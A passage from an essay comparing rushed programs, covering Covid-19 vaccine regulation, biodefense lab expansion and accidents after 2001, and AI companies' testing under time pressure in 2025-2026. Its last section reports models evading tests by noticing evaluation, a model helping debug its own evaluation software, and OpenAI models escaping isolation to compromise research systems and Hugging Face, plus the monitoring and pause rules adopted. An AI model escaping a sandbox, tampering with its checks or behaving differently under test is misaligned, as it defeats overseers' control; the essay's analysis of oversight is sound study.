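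The boards also checked what companies told the public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79 percent. Within a day, the monitoring board complained that the company had used outdated results. AstraZeneca then revised the figure to 76 percent. The difference was small, but nobody had been in a position to correct Cutter this way in 1955.

### The dispute over two months of follow-up

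The FDA can grant an emergency use authorization to an unlicensed product if its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency had already granted one in 2020 to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, on weak evidence. With a presidential election due on November 3, many people feared that it would do the same for a vaccine. On September 8 the heads of nine vaccine companies publicly pledged to seek authorization only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

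FDA scientists planned to ask for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, so that half the participants would have been observed for at least that long. Fink (2020) gave the agency's reasons in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*. Uncommon but serious immune reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks. Two months of follow-up would also show whether protection outlasted the body's first, general immune response, and might reveal early signs that protection was fading.

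The rule in the FDA's vaccine guidance made authorization before the election almost impossible. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports that, according to an official, the White House saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the rule. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, later testified that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, had refused to approve the guidance because of the rule, as The Hill's *House panel details Trump pressure on FDA for discredited COVID treatment, vaccines* reports. Trump, Meadows and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, also called Hahn to urge faster authorizations, officials told The New York Times (2020).

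On October 6, after weeks of waiting, the FDA published the criteria among the papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House approved the formal guidance shortly afterwards. Trump called it "Just another political hit job!", according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*.

The guidance was not legally binding, and the FDA had told the companies weeks earlier what it expected. The White House could delay the document but could not easily force a company to apply early or the agency's scientists to endorse weak data. Moderna had already agreed to wait until at least late November, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases* (2020). Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, publicly supported the FDA's independence. The companies also had a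 commercial reason to support it, since few people would want a vaccine they thought politicians had forced through.

The rule probably caused little delay. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had the safety data, so the final wait was at most eleven days. The full delay may have been somewhat longer, because after talks with the FDA Pfizer had dropped a very early look at the results, which might have come in October. Supply would have limited the benefit of starting earlier, since the first American shipment was only about 2.9 million doses. Still, more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by early December, so even a short delay in protecting nursing homes must have led to some deaths.

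The FDA was somewhat flexible in applying its rule that median follow-up be at least two months. By November 14, only 43.9 percent of everyone vaccinated in Pfizer's trial had two months of follow-up. The agency applied the median to the 37,586 participants who had enrolled by October 9. This was reasonable because Pfizer had later added teenagers and people with HIV, and counting later enrollees would have penalized the company for making the trial more representative.

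The FDA's advisers had already voted in favor of Pfizer's vaccine when White House chief of staff Mark Meadows reportedly told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn, on December 11, 2020, to authorize it that day or look for another job. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine that day and Moderna's a week later.

### Side effects too rare for the trials

Two months of follow-up can reveal a side effect that appears slowly, but not one that is very rare. If a side effect affects a proportion *r* of recipients, the chance that a trial vaccinating *n* people will include no cases is e^(−*nr*), the formula used earlier for the polio and swine flu vaccines. For a 95 percent chance of at least one case, the trial must vaccinate about 3/*r* people. The table applies this to side effect rates found later, and to the Guillain-Barré rate from 1976.

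| Side effect | Cases per million | People vaccinated in the trial | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none | People needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, at the 1976 rate | 10 | 21,720 | 0.22 | 80% | 300,000 |
| Severe allergic reaction (Pfizer) | 11.1 | 21,720 | 0.24 | 79% | 270,000 |
| Clots with low platelets (Janssen) | 3.2 | about 21,900 | 0.07 | 93% | 940,000 |
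| Heart inflammation in boys of 16 and 17 (Pfizer) | 106 | 53 at most | 0.006 | 99% | 28,000 |

Pfizer's trial would probably have missed even the side effect linked to the 1976 swine flu vaccine. It also included few teenage boys, who turned out to be at high risk of heart inflammation. The main safety analysis covered only 53 vaccinated people aged 16 and 17, of both sexes. The FDA had warned its advisers that wide use might reveal rarer or more serious reactions than the trial could.

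Severe allergic reactions appeared on the first day of vaccination in Britain because they usually begin within minutes of the injection. They were even less likely to appear in the trials because the trials had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

The clots took longer to detect. In March 2021 doctors in Norway, Germany and Austria noticed that some people who had recently received AstraZeneca's vaccine had blood clots and, strangely, very few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Norway had five such cases among only about 130,000 people vaccinated. Many European countries suspended the vaccine, and several later restricted it to older people, who were at higher risk from Covid-19 and lower risk from clots.

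On April 13, 2021, American officials recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine, which uses similar technology to AstraZeneca's, after six reports of blood clots with low platelets among about 6.8 million doses. Anyone could submit a report to the national reporting system, so the reports alone were weak evidence that the vaccine was responsible. But the combination of clots and low platelets was so unusual that six reports were enough to concern officials. They lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning for women under 50. By the spring of 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

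Heart inflammation was harder to recognize because young men sometimes get it without being vaccinated. Israel, which had vaccinated quickly, saw more cases than usual in the spring of 2021, and the American military found cases among its troops. Epidemiologists then compared reports with the number expected by age and sex. The excess was largest in males in their teens and early twenties, within a few days of the second dose. Most patients recovered quickly. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, and that autumn Finland and Sweden stopped offering Moderna's vaccine to young men because its risk appeared to be higher than Pfizer's.

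### The Emergent contamination

In June 2020 the government reserved space at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant under a $628 million order. The plant made the active ingredient for both the AstraZeneca and the Janssen vaccines. Each vaccine uses a different harmless virus to carry the genetic instructions for the spike protein into cells, so making both in one building created an obvious risk of mixing them up.

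An FDA inspection in April 2020 found problems at the plant, and that June a Warp Speed manufacturing expert warned that it had too few trained staff and would need close monitoring. The wider industry was also short of staff. GAO reported in February 2021 that 16 military personnel were filling in as quality control staff at two vaccine factories, which it did not name.

In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson's tests showed that a batch of its vaccine made by Emergent was contaminated with the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the companies discarded enough material for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors visited the plant in April and found poor cleaning, badly trained workers and an inadequate investigation of the contamination. Production stopped for more than three months. In June the FDA decided that about 60 million more Johnson & Johnson doses could not be used and released about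 10 million. House investigators concluded in 2022 that Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine in all. They also found that staff had removed quality-control tags from containers shortly before an FDA visit.

Nobody is known to have received a contaminated dose. The FDA had not yet authorized the plant, so none of its Janssen vaccine could go to Americans, and the Janssen doses already in use came from the Netherlands. (About four million AstraZeneca doses made in Baltimore had gone to Canada and Mexico after passing tests.) The rule that a factory needs its own authorization protected patients when the factory's internal controls failed. But the early orders had put vaccine as well as money at risk. Most of the world was short of vaccine in the spring of 2021, and the lost doses could have protected millions of people.

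### Early approvals in Russia and China

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after testing it on 76 people, none of whom received a placebo. A large trial began afterwards. China authorized a vaccine for its military in June and began giving others to selected workers in July, also before large trials had produced results. By late November, about a million Chinese people had received vaccines from one manufacturer, Sinopharm.

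Most of these vaccines turned out to work. Sputnik V's developers reported 91.6 percent efficacy in February 2021, although outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data and neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union's regulator approved it. Sinopharm reported 79 percent. Results for Sinovac, another Chinese vaccine, ranged from 51 percent in Brazil to 84 percent in Turkey.

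These successes do not show that the early approvals were sound. CureVac's candidate and the first Sanofi formula had also looked promising in small trials, and a government using Russia's standard could have approved either. Russia gained little time by approving early, because it began mass vaccination in December, the same month as the United States. It may also have lost some public trust. In polls in spring 2021, most Russians said they were unwilling to take the vaccine.

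### Criticisms and later assessments

Critics of Warp Speed object that it gave manufacturers almost complete protection from lawsuits. Under an emergency declaration in March 2020, injured people could sue only for willful misconduct. Otherwise they could apply to a federal compensation fund, which had a one-year filing deadline and paid nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025 the fund had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid-19 products and had compensated only a few dozen people. Defenders reply that companies would not have supplied hundreds of millions of doses without protection, and insurers' refusal to cover swine flu vaccine makers in 1976 supports them. But that only justifies shielding the companies, which the 1976 law did while still letting injured people sue the government.

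The program's name and the president's promises also made people suspicious. The share of American adults who said they would take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, then recovered to 60 percent in November. Regulators could respond that they had done much of their work in public. The FDA livestreamed its advisers' meeting on Pfizer's vaccine, as RAPS's *Thumbs up on Pfizer COVID vax from FDA's VRBPAC* (2020) notes, and published its analysis beforehand. By contrast, the advisers who recommended the polio vaccine in 1955 had never heard about Bernice Eddy's paralyzed monkeys.

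A report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis criticized the White House for holding up the FDA's safety guidance. A later House report blamed two FDA leaders for completing the first vaccine reviews too quickly, according to Citeline's *US House Coronavirus Subcommittee Report May Turn Up Heat On FDA*. The complaint about speed is stronger for the full license of August 2021, which helped employers justify vaccine mandates, than for the emergency decision, which was made when thousands of people were dying each day.

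Scientists also regretted losing the placebo groups. Once the vaccines were available, the companies offered them to volunteers who had received a placebo, and *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that this made long-term blinded comparison impossible. The FDA had said that authorization was not a reason to end blinded follow-up immediately. Pfizer and BioNTech replied that they had an "ethical responsibility" to those volunteers, according to Associated Press' *US experts convene to decide whether to OK Pfizer vaccine* (2020). They proposed to offer them the vaccine gradually, starting with those at most risk. It would have been hard to ask a 70-year-old to stay unprotected through the winter for better data. Their trial still yielded about six months of comparison, and efficacy averaged 91 percent but declined over that period. After that, researchers had to compare people who had chosen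 vaccination with people who had not, which is much less reliable.

Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented vary greatly. A widely cited 2022 modeling study estimated that they prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. In 2025 a team led by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used more cautious assumptions and estimated a total of about 2.5 million through 2024. Even the lower figure is far larger than the known number of deaths from side effects.

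There is also now some evidence on delayed harm. In a French study of about 28 million adults under 60, published in December 2025, those who had received an mRNA vaccine were about 25 percent less likely than unvaccinated adults to die of any cause over almost four years. The vaccine probably didn't cause the whole difference, since healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated, just as Mayak's workers were healthier than other Russians. But a large delayed increase in deaths would probably have shown up in the data.

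The ability to repeat the program has proved less durable. *Maintaining Warp Speed* praised the program's central leadership but criticized the program for being temporary, reactive and specific to Covid-19. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that the technology protected poorly against respiratory viruses. Many vaccine scientists disagreed and warned that the country was giving up its fastest way to respond to the next pandemic.

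## The expansion of biodefense after the 2001 anthrax letters

Unlike Warp Speed's vaccine makers, researchers preparing for a biological attack usually have to keep the dangerous agent to test vaccines, treatments and detectors. Each laboratory that holds the agent may strengthen the country's defenses, but the agent can also escape or be stolen from there. AI developers would face the same problem if they had to keep dangerous systems to test defenses against them.

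In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organizations and two senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax and five died. The letters came within weeks of September 11, and officials feared a larger attack would follow.

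### Money, laboratories and people

Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, and totaled around $60 billion over the following decade. Much of the new research money went into buildings. Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4, and call those at levels 3 and 4 high-containment laboratories. BSL-3 laboratories handle agents that can spread through the air and may kill, such as anthrax. BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola, which had no vaccine or treatment at the time.

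| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $53 million (2001) | over $1.5 billion (2003) |
| BSL-4 laboratories | 5 (before the attacks) | 15 (2007, at least one only planned) |
| State public health BSL-3 laboratories | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| High-containment laboratories registered to hold listed agents | 1,362 (2008) | 1,495 (2010) |
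| People cleared to handle listed agents | unknown | nearly 15,000 (2008) |

There is no earlier figure for people because, until a 2002 law, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received the listed agents. The law extended registration to everyone who possessed them and required background checks on staff. The 2008 figure comes from a commission that Congress set up to study weapons of mass destruction.

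The registered laboratories were only part of the total. Two government surveys in 2005 tried to count working BSL-3 laboratories. One found 292 and the other more than 600. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) reports that none of the 12 federal agencies asked knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. None was responsible for finding out, although the FBI wanted the information for its investigations. The word "laboratory" was also ambiguous, since one building might contain several. Some owners were building to BSL-3 standards in case they needed them later, but planned to do less dangerous work at first.

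Nobody knew how many laboratories the country needed, either. Each agency had judged its own needs. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that a single body assess the need for laboratories, their combined risk and the oversight they required. White House security staff eventually replied that such an assessment would not be a good use of national security resources, but did not explain how they had decided this. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

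The White House science office also denied that the risk had grown, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). GAO answered that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so more laboratories mean more risk overall. But this follows only if the average laboratory does not become safer, because

expected accidents = number of laboratories × average accidents per laboratory.

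The number of registered laboratories grew by about 10 percent between 2008 and 2010, so a 9 percent fall in the average accident rate would have kept the total number of accidents level. For BSL-4 laboratories, whose number tripled, the rate would have needed to fall by two-thirds. That seems unlikely, since experts told GAO that new laboratories with less experience would be riskier. The science office may have been right about 2008 to 2010, but it had no national count to show it.

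There were also no national standards for building these laboratories. In 2007 the power failed at CDC's new BSL-4 laboratory in Atlanta, though nothing escaped. Investigators found that construction workers digging next door had earlier cut a cable that grounded the building's electrical system. Nobody had noticed, and local building codes did not require anyone to check.

### Evidence that the anthrax came from inside

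The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had helped investigators examine one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The Justice Department set out its case in 2010. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which many laboratories used, but the bacteria included variants with four unusual genetic mutations. Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain and found all four mutations in only eight. They used records to trace all eight to one flask, which Ivins had created and looked after. He had also worked unusually late at night in the laboratory just before the mailings, and prosecutors argued that he had given the FBI a misleading sample. They suggested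 that he had wanted to save a troubled vaccine program.

Well over 100 people had access to material from the flask, and no physical evidence placed Ivins at the mailbox. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the mailed material at the institute without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same institute. In 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth $5.8 million.

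In 2008, seven years into its investigation, the FBI asked for an outside review of its science. The review was done by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The committee confirmed the strain but concluded in *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* that the scientific evidence was not enough to establish where the letters' anthrax came from. The genetic match was consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask, but the FBI had not fully explored whether the same mutations could have arisen separately. The samples were also imperfect evidence because laboratories under suspicion had supplied their own samples.

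The review did not clear Ivins. The committee judged only the scientific evidence, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011). The evidence that the anthrax came from an American biodefense program is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that Ivins mailed it. If he did not, the culprit is more likely to be someone else with access to the same material than a foreign enemy.

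If the attack came from an insider, the country responded by giving many more people access to dangerous agents. The new background checks would not necessarily have stopped someone like Ivins, who already had a security clearance. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that his mental health history should have disqualified him. He had agreed to let the Army see his records, but nobody had followed up. In 2012 the government added rules for continuing checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents.

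### The unreported infections at Texas A&M

On February 9, 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment on Brucella, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness. She was highly experienced with tuberculosis but had no authorization or specific training to work with Brucella. Tuberculosis normally infects people who breathe it in, while Brucella can also enter through the eyes. Her protective glasses did not fit tightly, and investigators concluded that she was infected through her eyes.

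CDC inspected the university 13 days later, but neither CDC nor the researcher had any way of knowing about the infection. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. She remembered the experiment only after further tests, and a state laboratory confirmed the infection on April 16. According to CDC, the disease might have reached her heart or nervous system if she had not remembered. It rarely spreads between people, but with another agent she could have infected others during those weeks.

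The law required the university to report the infection immediately, but it did not do so for about a year. When GAO auditors visited in November 2006 and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a listed agent, officials who knew about the case did not mention it. The university's biosafety officer later gave the auditors an investigation report dated June 2006 that discussed events from 2007. He was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training who had taken the job when his predecessor retired.

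The infection became public because the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Texas, asked for the university's records. The group then learned that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. In June 2007 CDC stopped all the university's work with listed agents, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine. CDC had strong authority to stop work, but could use it only after outsiders discovered what the university had not reported.

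The Q fever cases were less clear than the Brucella infection, because a positive blood test does not show when or where someone was exposed. GAO found confusion about what counted as an exposure. It also identified reasons not to report accidents, including bad publicity, the risk of losing grants and a belief that an infected worker is almost always to blame. Experts recommended a reporting system like aviation's, which keeps people's names off reports of mistakes. The government clarified the definition of exposure in 2010 and set up an anonymous hotline.

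### The CDC exposures of 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta that prepared for bioterrorism sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure laboratories. The staff believed they had killed the bacteria but had not checked properly. About a week later somebody noticed bacteria growing. CDC announced that about 75 employees might have been exposed and offered them antibiotics, and none fell ill.

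As at Cutter Laboratories in 1955, people had trusted a process for killing a dangerous agent more than their tests justified. CDC found that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the work. The laboratory's staff had already had a warning in 2006, when it sent out anthrax it wrongly believed was harmless.

While investigating, CDC's leaders learned of another accident. The agency's influenza laboratory had sent the Department of Agriculture a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. The recipients discovered this in May and told the influenza laboratory, but CDC's director didn't learn of it until about six weeks later. On July 11 CDC halted shipments of dangerous biological material, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

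CDC enforced the safety rules at other institutions, so Agriculture Department inspectors came in when CDC's own laboratory broke them. This was more independent than letting CDC inspect itself, but CDC and the Agriculture Department jointly ran the program that oversaw such laboratories, and both had laboratories of their own. GAO concluded in October 2017 that the program still lacked key elements of effective oversight, including independence, according to The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*.

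The rush to expand biodefense contributed indirectly to the accidents at Texas A&M and CDC, because the government funded laboratories faster than it developed a system to oversee them. No emergency deadline forced either laboratory to skip a check, and the 2014 accident happened 13 years after the attacks. In 2015 the Army admitted that one of its sites had been mistakenly sending out live anthrax for about a decade, eventually to nearly 200 laboratories.

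### The smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003

Smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people it infected, until vaccination eradicated it. The last natural case was in 1977, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus. After the anthrax letters, American officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might also have it.

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the military would vaccinate about 500,000 troops against smallpox. The government also wanted to vaccinate up to 500,000 civilian health workers who would treat the first patients, then as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers. The military largely met its goal. The civilian campaign began in January 2003 and had vaccinated 39,213 people by the end of the year, about 8 percent of its first target.

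A 2005 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association covered 37,901 of these volunteers. Doctors had expected some serious reactions to the vaccine, which contains a live virus related to smallpox, but not the 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart, or about one in 1,800 volunteers. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million people would have led to about 5,500 cases. There were also 10 heart attacks or similar events, and three volunteers died, though researchers could not show that the vaccine was responsible. In March, officials began turning away people with heart disease.

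The campaign was struggling before the heart cases appeared. Some hospitals refused to take part, partly because newly vaccinated staff could infect vulnerable patients with the vaccine virus. Congress did not create a compensation fund for injured volunteers until the end of April, after most volunteers had come forward. American troops invaded Iraq in March and found no smallpox. The government had never explained how likely it thought an attack was, so health workers could not easily judge whether vaccination was worth the risk.

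Suppose the vaccine had caused all three deaths, a rate of 79 per million. Vaccination would then have saved more volunteers than it killed only if an unvaccinated health worker's chance of catching smallpox was above

0.000079 / 0.30 = 0.00026, or about 1 in 3,800.

This assumes that the vaccine always works and must be given in advance. But it can still protect people who receive it within several days of exposure, and smallpox spreads more slowly than influenza. A stockpile was therefore a much better alternative than it had been for swine flu in 1976. The government could have vaccinated a small team of volunteers in each state and kept the rest of the vaccine ready. The failed campaign left the government with roughly this arrangement.

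### What the expansion achieved

The United States has had no comparable biological attack since 2001. Such attacks were already rare, so their absence is weak evidence that the new defenses deterred one. The best evidence of benefits comes from natural outbreaks.

Federal biodefense programs supported two antibody treatments for Ebola, which researchers tested during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began in 2018. About a third of the patients who received either one died, compared with about half of those given an older treatment. Developing these drugs required high-containment laboratories. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some of the same laboratories tested vaccines and treatments in animals. The federal office created in 2006 to develop biodefense drugs managed much of Warp Speed's vaccine funding.

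The smallpox stockpile turned out to be useful against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. The government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine for people who could not take the old one. Americans received more than a million doses, and the vaccine gave good protection. But about 20 million earlier doses had expired, and the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses when the outbreak began. The government had also stockpiled a smallpox drug, tecovirimat, which it had approved based on animal studies because there were no smallpox patients to test it on. In 2024 a trial found that the drug did not heal mpox sores any faster than a placebo.

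Officials also bought defenses against another anthrax attack at the expense of preparing for other threats. An $877 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine ended in 2006 without producing one. For much of the 2010s, purchases of an older anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions took up nearly half the national stockpile's budget, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation. The company's factory later contaminated Covid-19 vaccine. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the stockpile was badly short of masks.

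The Ebola drugs alone may justify several laboratories, but the benefits do not justify the size of the expansion, because nobody worked out how many laboratories the research required. A smaller number with steady funding and experienced staff might have produced most of the benefits with less risk of accidents.

### Rules on dangerous pathogen research since 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Supporters argue that it helps them anticipate how diseases will evolve. After the 2014 accidents, the government stopped funding some of these experiments on influenza and related threats, then allowed funding again in 2017 under case-by-case review.

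A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for the policy to be replaced within 120 days. In the meantime, NIH suspended American projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and ended funding for some work abroad. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is treatable.

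The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It sorts federally funded research as follows.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that might become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if reviewers find that it does not meet the definition |
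| Life sciences research in countries of concern, or elsewhere abroad with people or institutions of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and local oversight |

Research falls under the first ban if it could cause serious harm to society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results. These include making an agent more contagious, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Officials must judge the risk of each experiment instead of checking the agent against a list. This could catch dangers that a list would miss, but it makes it harder to tell which experiments are banned. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh a project's medical benefits against its possible harm, so it is unclear whether a large enough benefit could exempt a project.

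Scientists must assess whether their own proposals meet the definition and certify the result. If a funded project unexpectedly meets it, they must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognize and report such research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and so can their institutions. A single outside panel will review borderline projects, normally within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency, and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists certify as safe. The panel is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up, its members can include officials, and the agencies do not have to follow its recommendations.

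The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of stricter rules worried about the vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict.

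Funding agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. Existing suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place. Purely computational work is generally exempt. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require a new law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a similar gap in a separate federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

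The funding ban would not have prevented the accidents at Texas A&M or CDC, because neither involved making an agent more dangerous. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft biosafety policy that is more relevant to them. NIH's current rules cover only research with engineered genetic material, whereas the draft would also cover natural agents that cause disease. It also proposes that institutions report every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including possible exposures. This would leave less room for argument over cases like the Q fever infections, but NIH would still depend on institutions to report their own incidents, which Texas A&M failed to do despite a legal duty.

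## AI companies and software defenders under time pressure, 2025 and 2026

The laboratories that kept dangerous agents for biodefense were the main source of information about their own accidents. The companies building the most capable AI systems are in a similar position because they write most of their own safety rules, run most of the tests and decide when to stop. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published accounts of what went wrong in 2026.

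Neither company is running a crash program in the full sense. Both have exceptional funding, but no government has given them emergency authority, and their usual deadline is a competitor's next release. A company that misses it loses customers, but nobody dies as a result. AI companies often add that a less careful rival might then take the lead, a risk that is much harder to assess.

### Less time to test

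In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. A person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, recalled having six months.

Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is. Testers want to know the most a model can do, but a model often fails at first because they have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. They may need weeks to fix this, and if they run out of time, they will underestimate the model. Companies commonly promise to test a model's abilities fully, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for companies. METR said in 2025 that it had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 model. It had more time with GPT-5 that summer, at four weeks.

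Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, less than two weeks after giving an early version to Apollo Research, an AI testing group. The group declined to give a formal assessment. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that its good behavior proved little, and the group would have needed many more experiments to learn much.

### Changes to the companies' promises

METR also found that companies commonly promise to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before suitable safeguards are ready. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. But the revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to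 announce the change and still be more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready in time. The new version turned much of that commitment into goals and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In exchange, Anthropic promised more information, including a risk report every three to six months.

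In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race lets AI developers decide how much risk the public should bear. They contrast this with nuclear power, where Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people but held that experts should measure risks and elected governments should decide which to accept. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the criticism applies well to OpenAI's clause about competitors, because the clause makes the acceptable risk depend partly on what the least careful company does.

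Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Developers can still change a framework, even to weaken it, if they publish the new version and their reasons. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the California law and a European code of practice.

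### The model that helped to debug its own tests

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* reports that Anthropic staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. The company acknowledged "a potential risk where a misaligned model could influence" that software and said it was actively monitoring the risk.

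The evaluation software sets the tasks, runs the model's answers and scores them. If a test measures whether a model can help someone attack computer networks, and a faulty repair makes the scoring program reject some correct answers, the model will look less dangerous than it is. A scheming model might introduce such a fault on purpose, but an honest one could introduce it by mistake, and a tired engineer might accept the repair without fully understanding it. One easy check is to run an older model through the repaired software and see whether its scores have changed. Another is to have a person or a different model review every change.

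The essay says, without citing a source, that nobody independently verified the repairs. There is also no evidence that the model's work distorted any result. The card does show that the schedule was tight enough for Anthropic to accept a conflict of interest it had recognized.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, and had isolated them from the outside world. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the isolation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and, without being told to target it, parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

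OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On August 7 it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

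The pause was partial, like NASA's after the Apollo 1 fire. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI moved safety research into the more secure environments first. It used the pause to strengthen the isolation and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

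The company also set a rule for emergencies. If monitoring found that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Like the stopping rule in Pfizer's vaccine trial, the rule set in advance how much evidence was enough. It also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue.

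By September 11 OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### The escape of September 20

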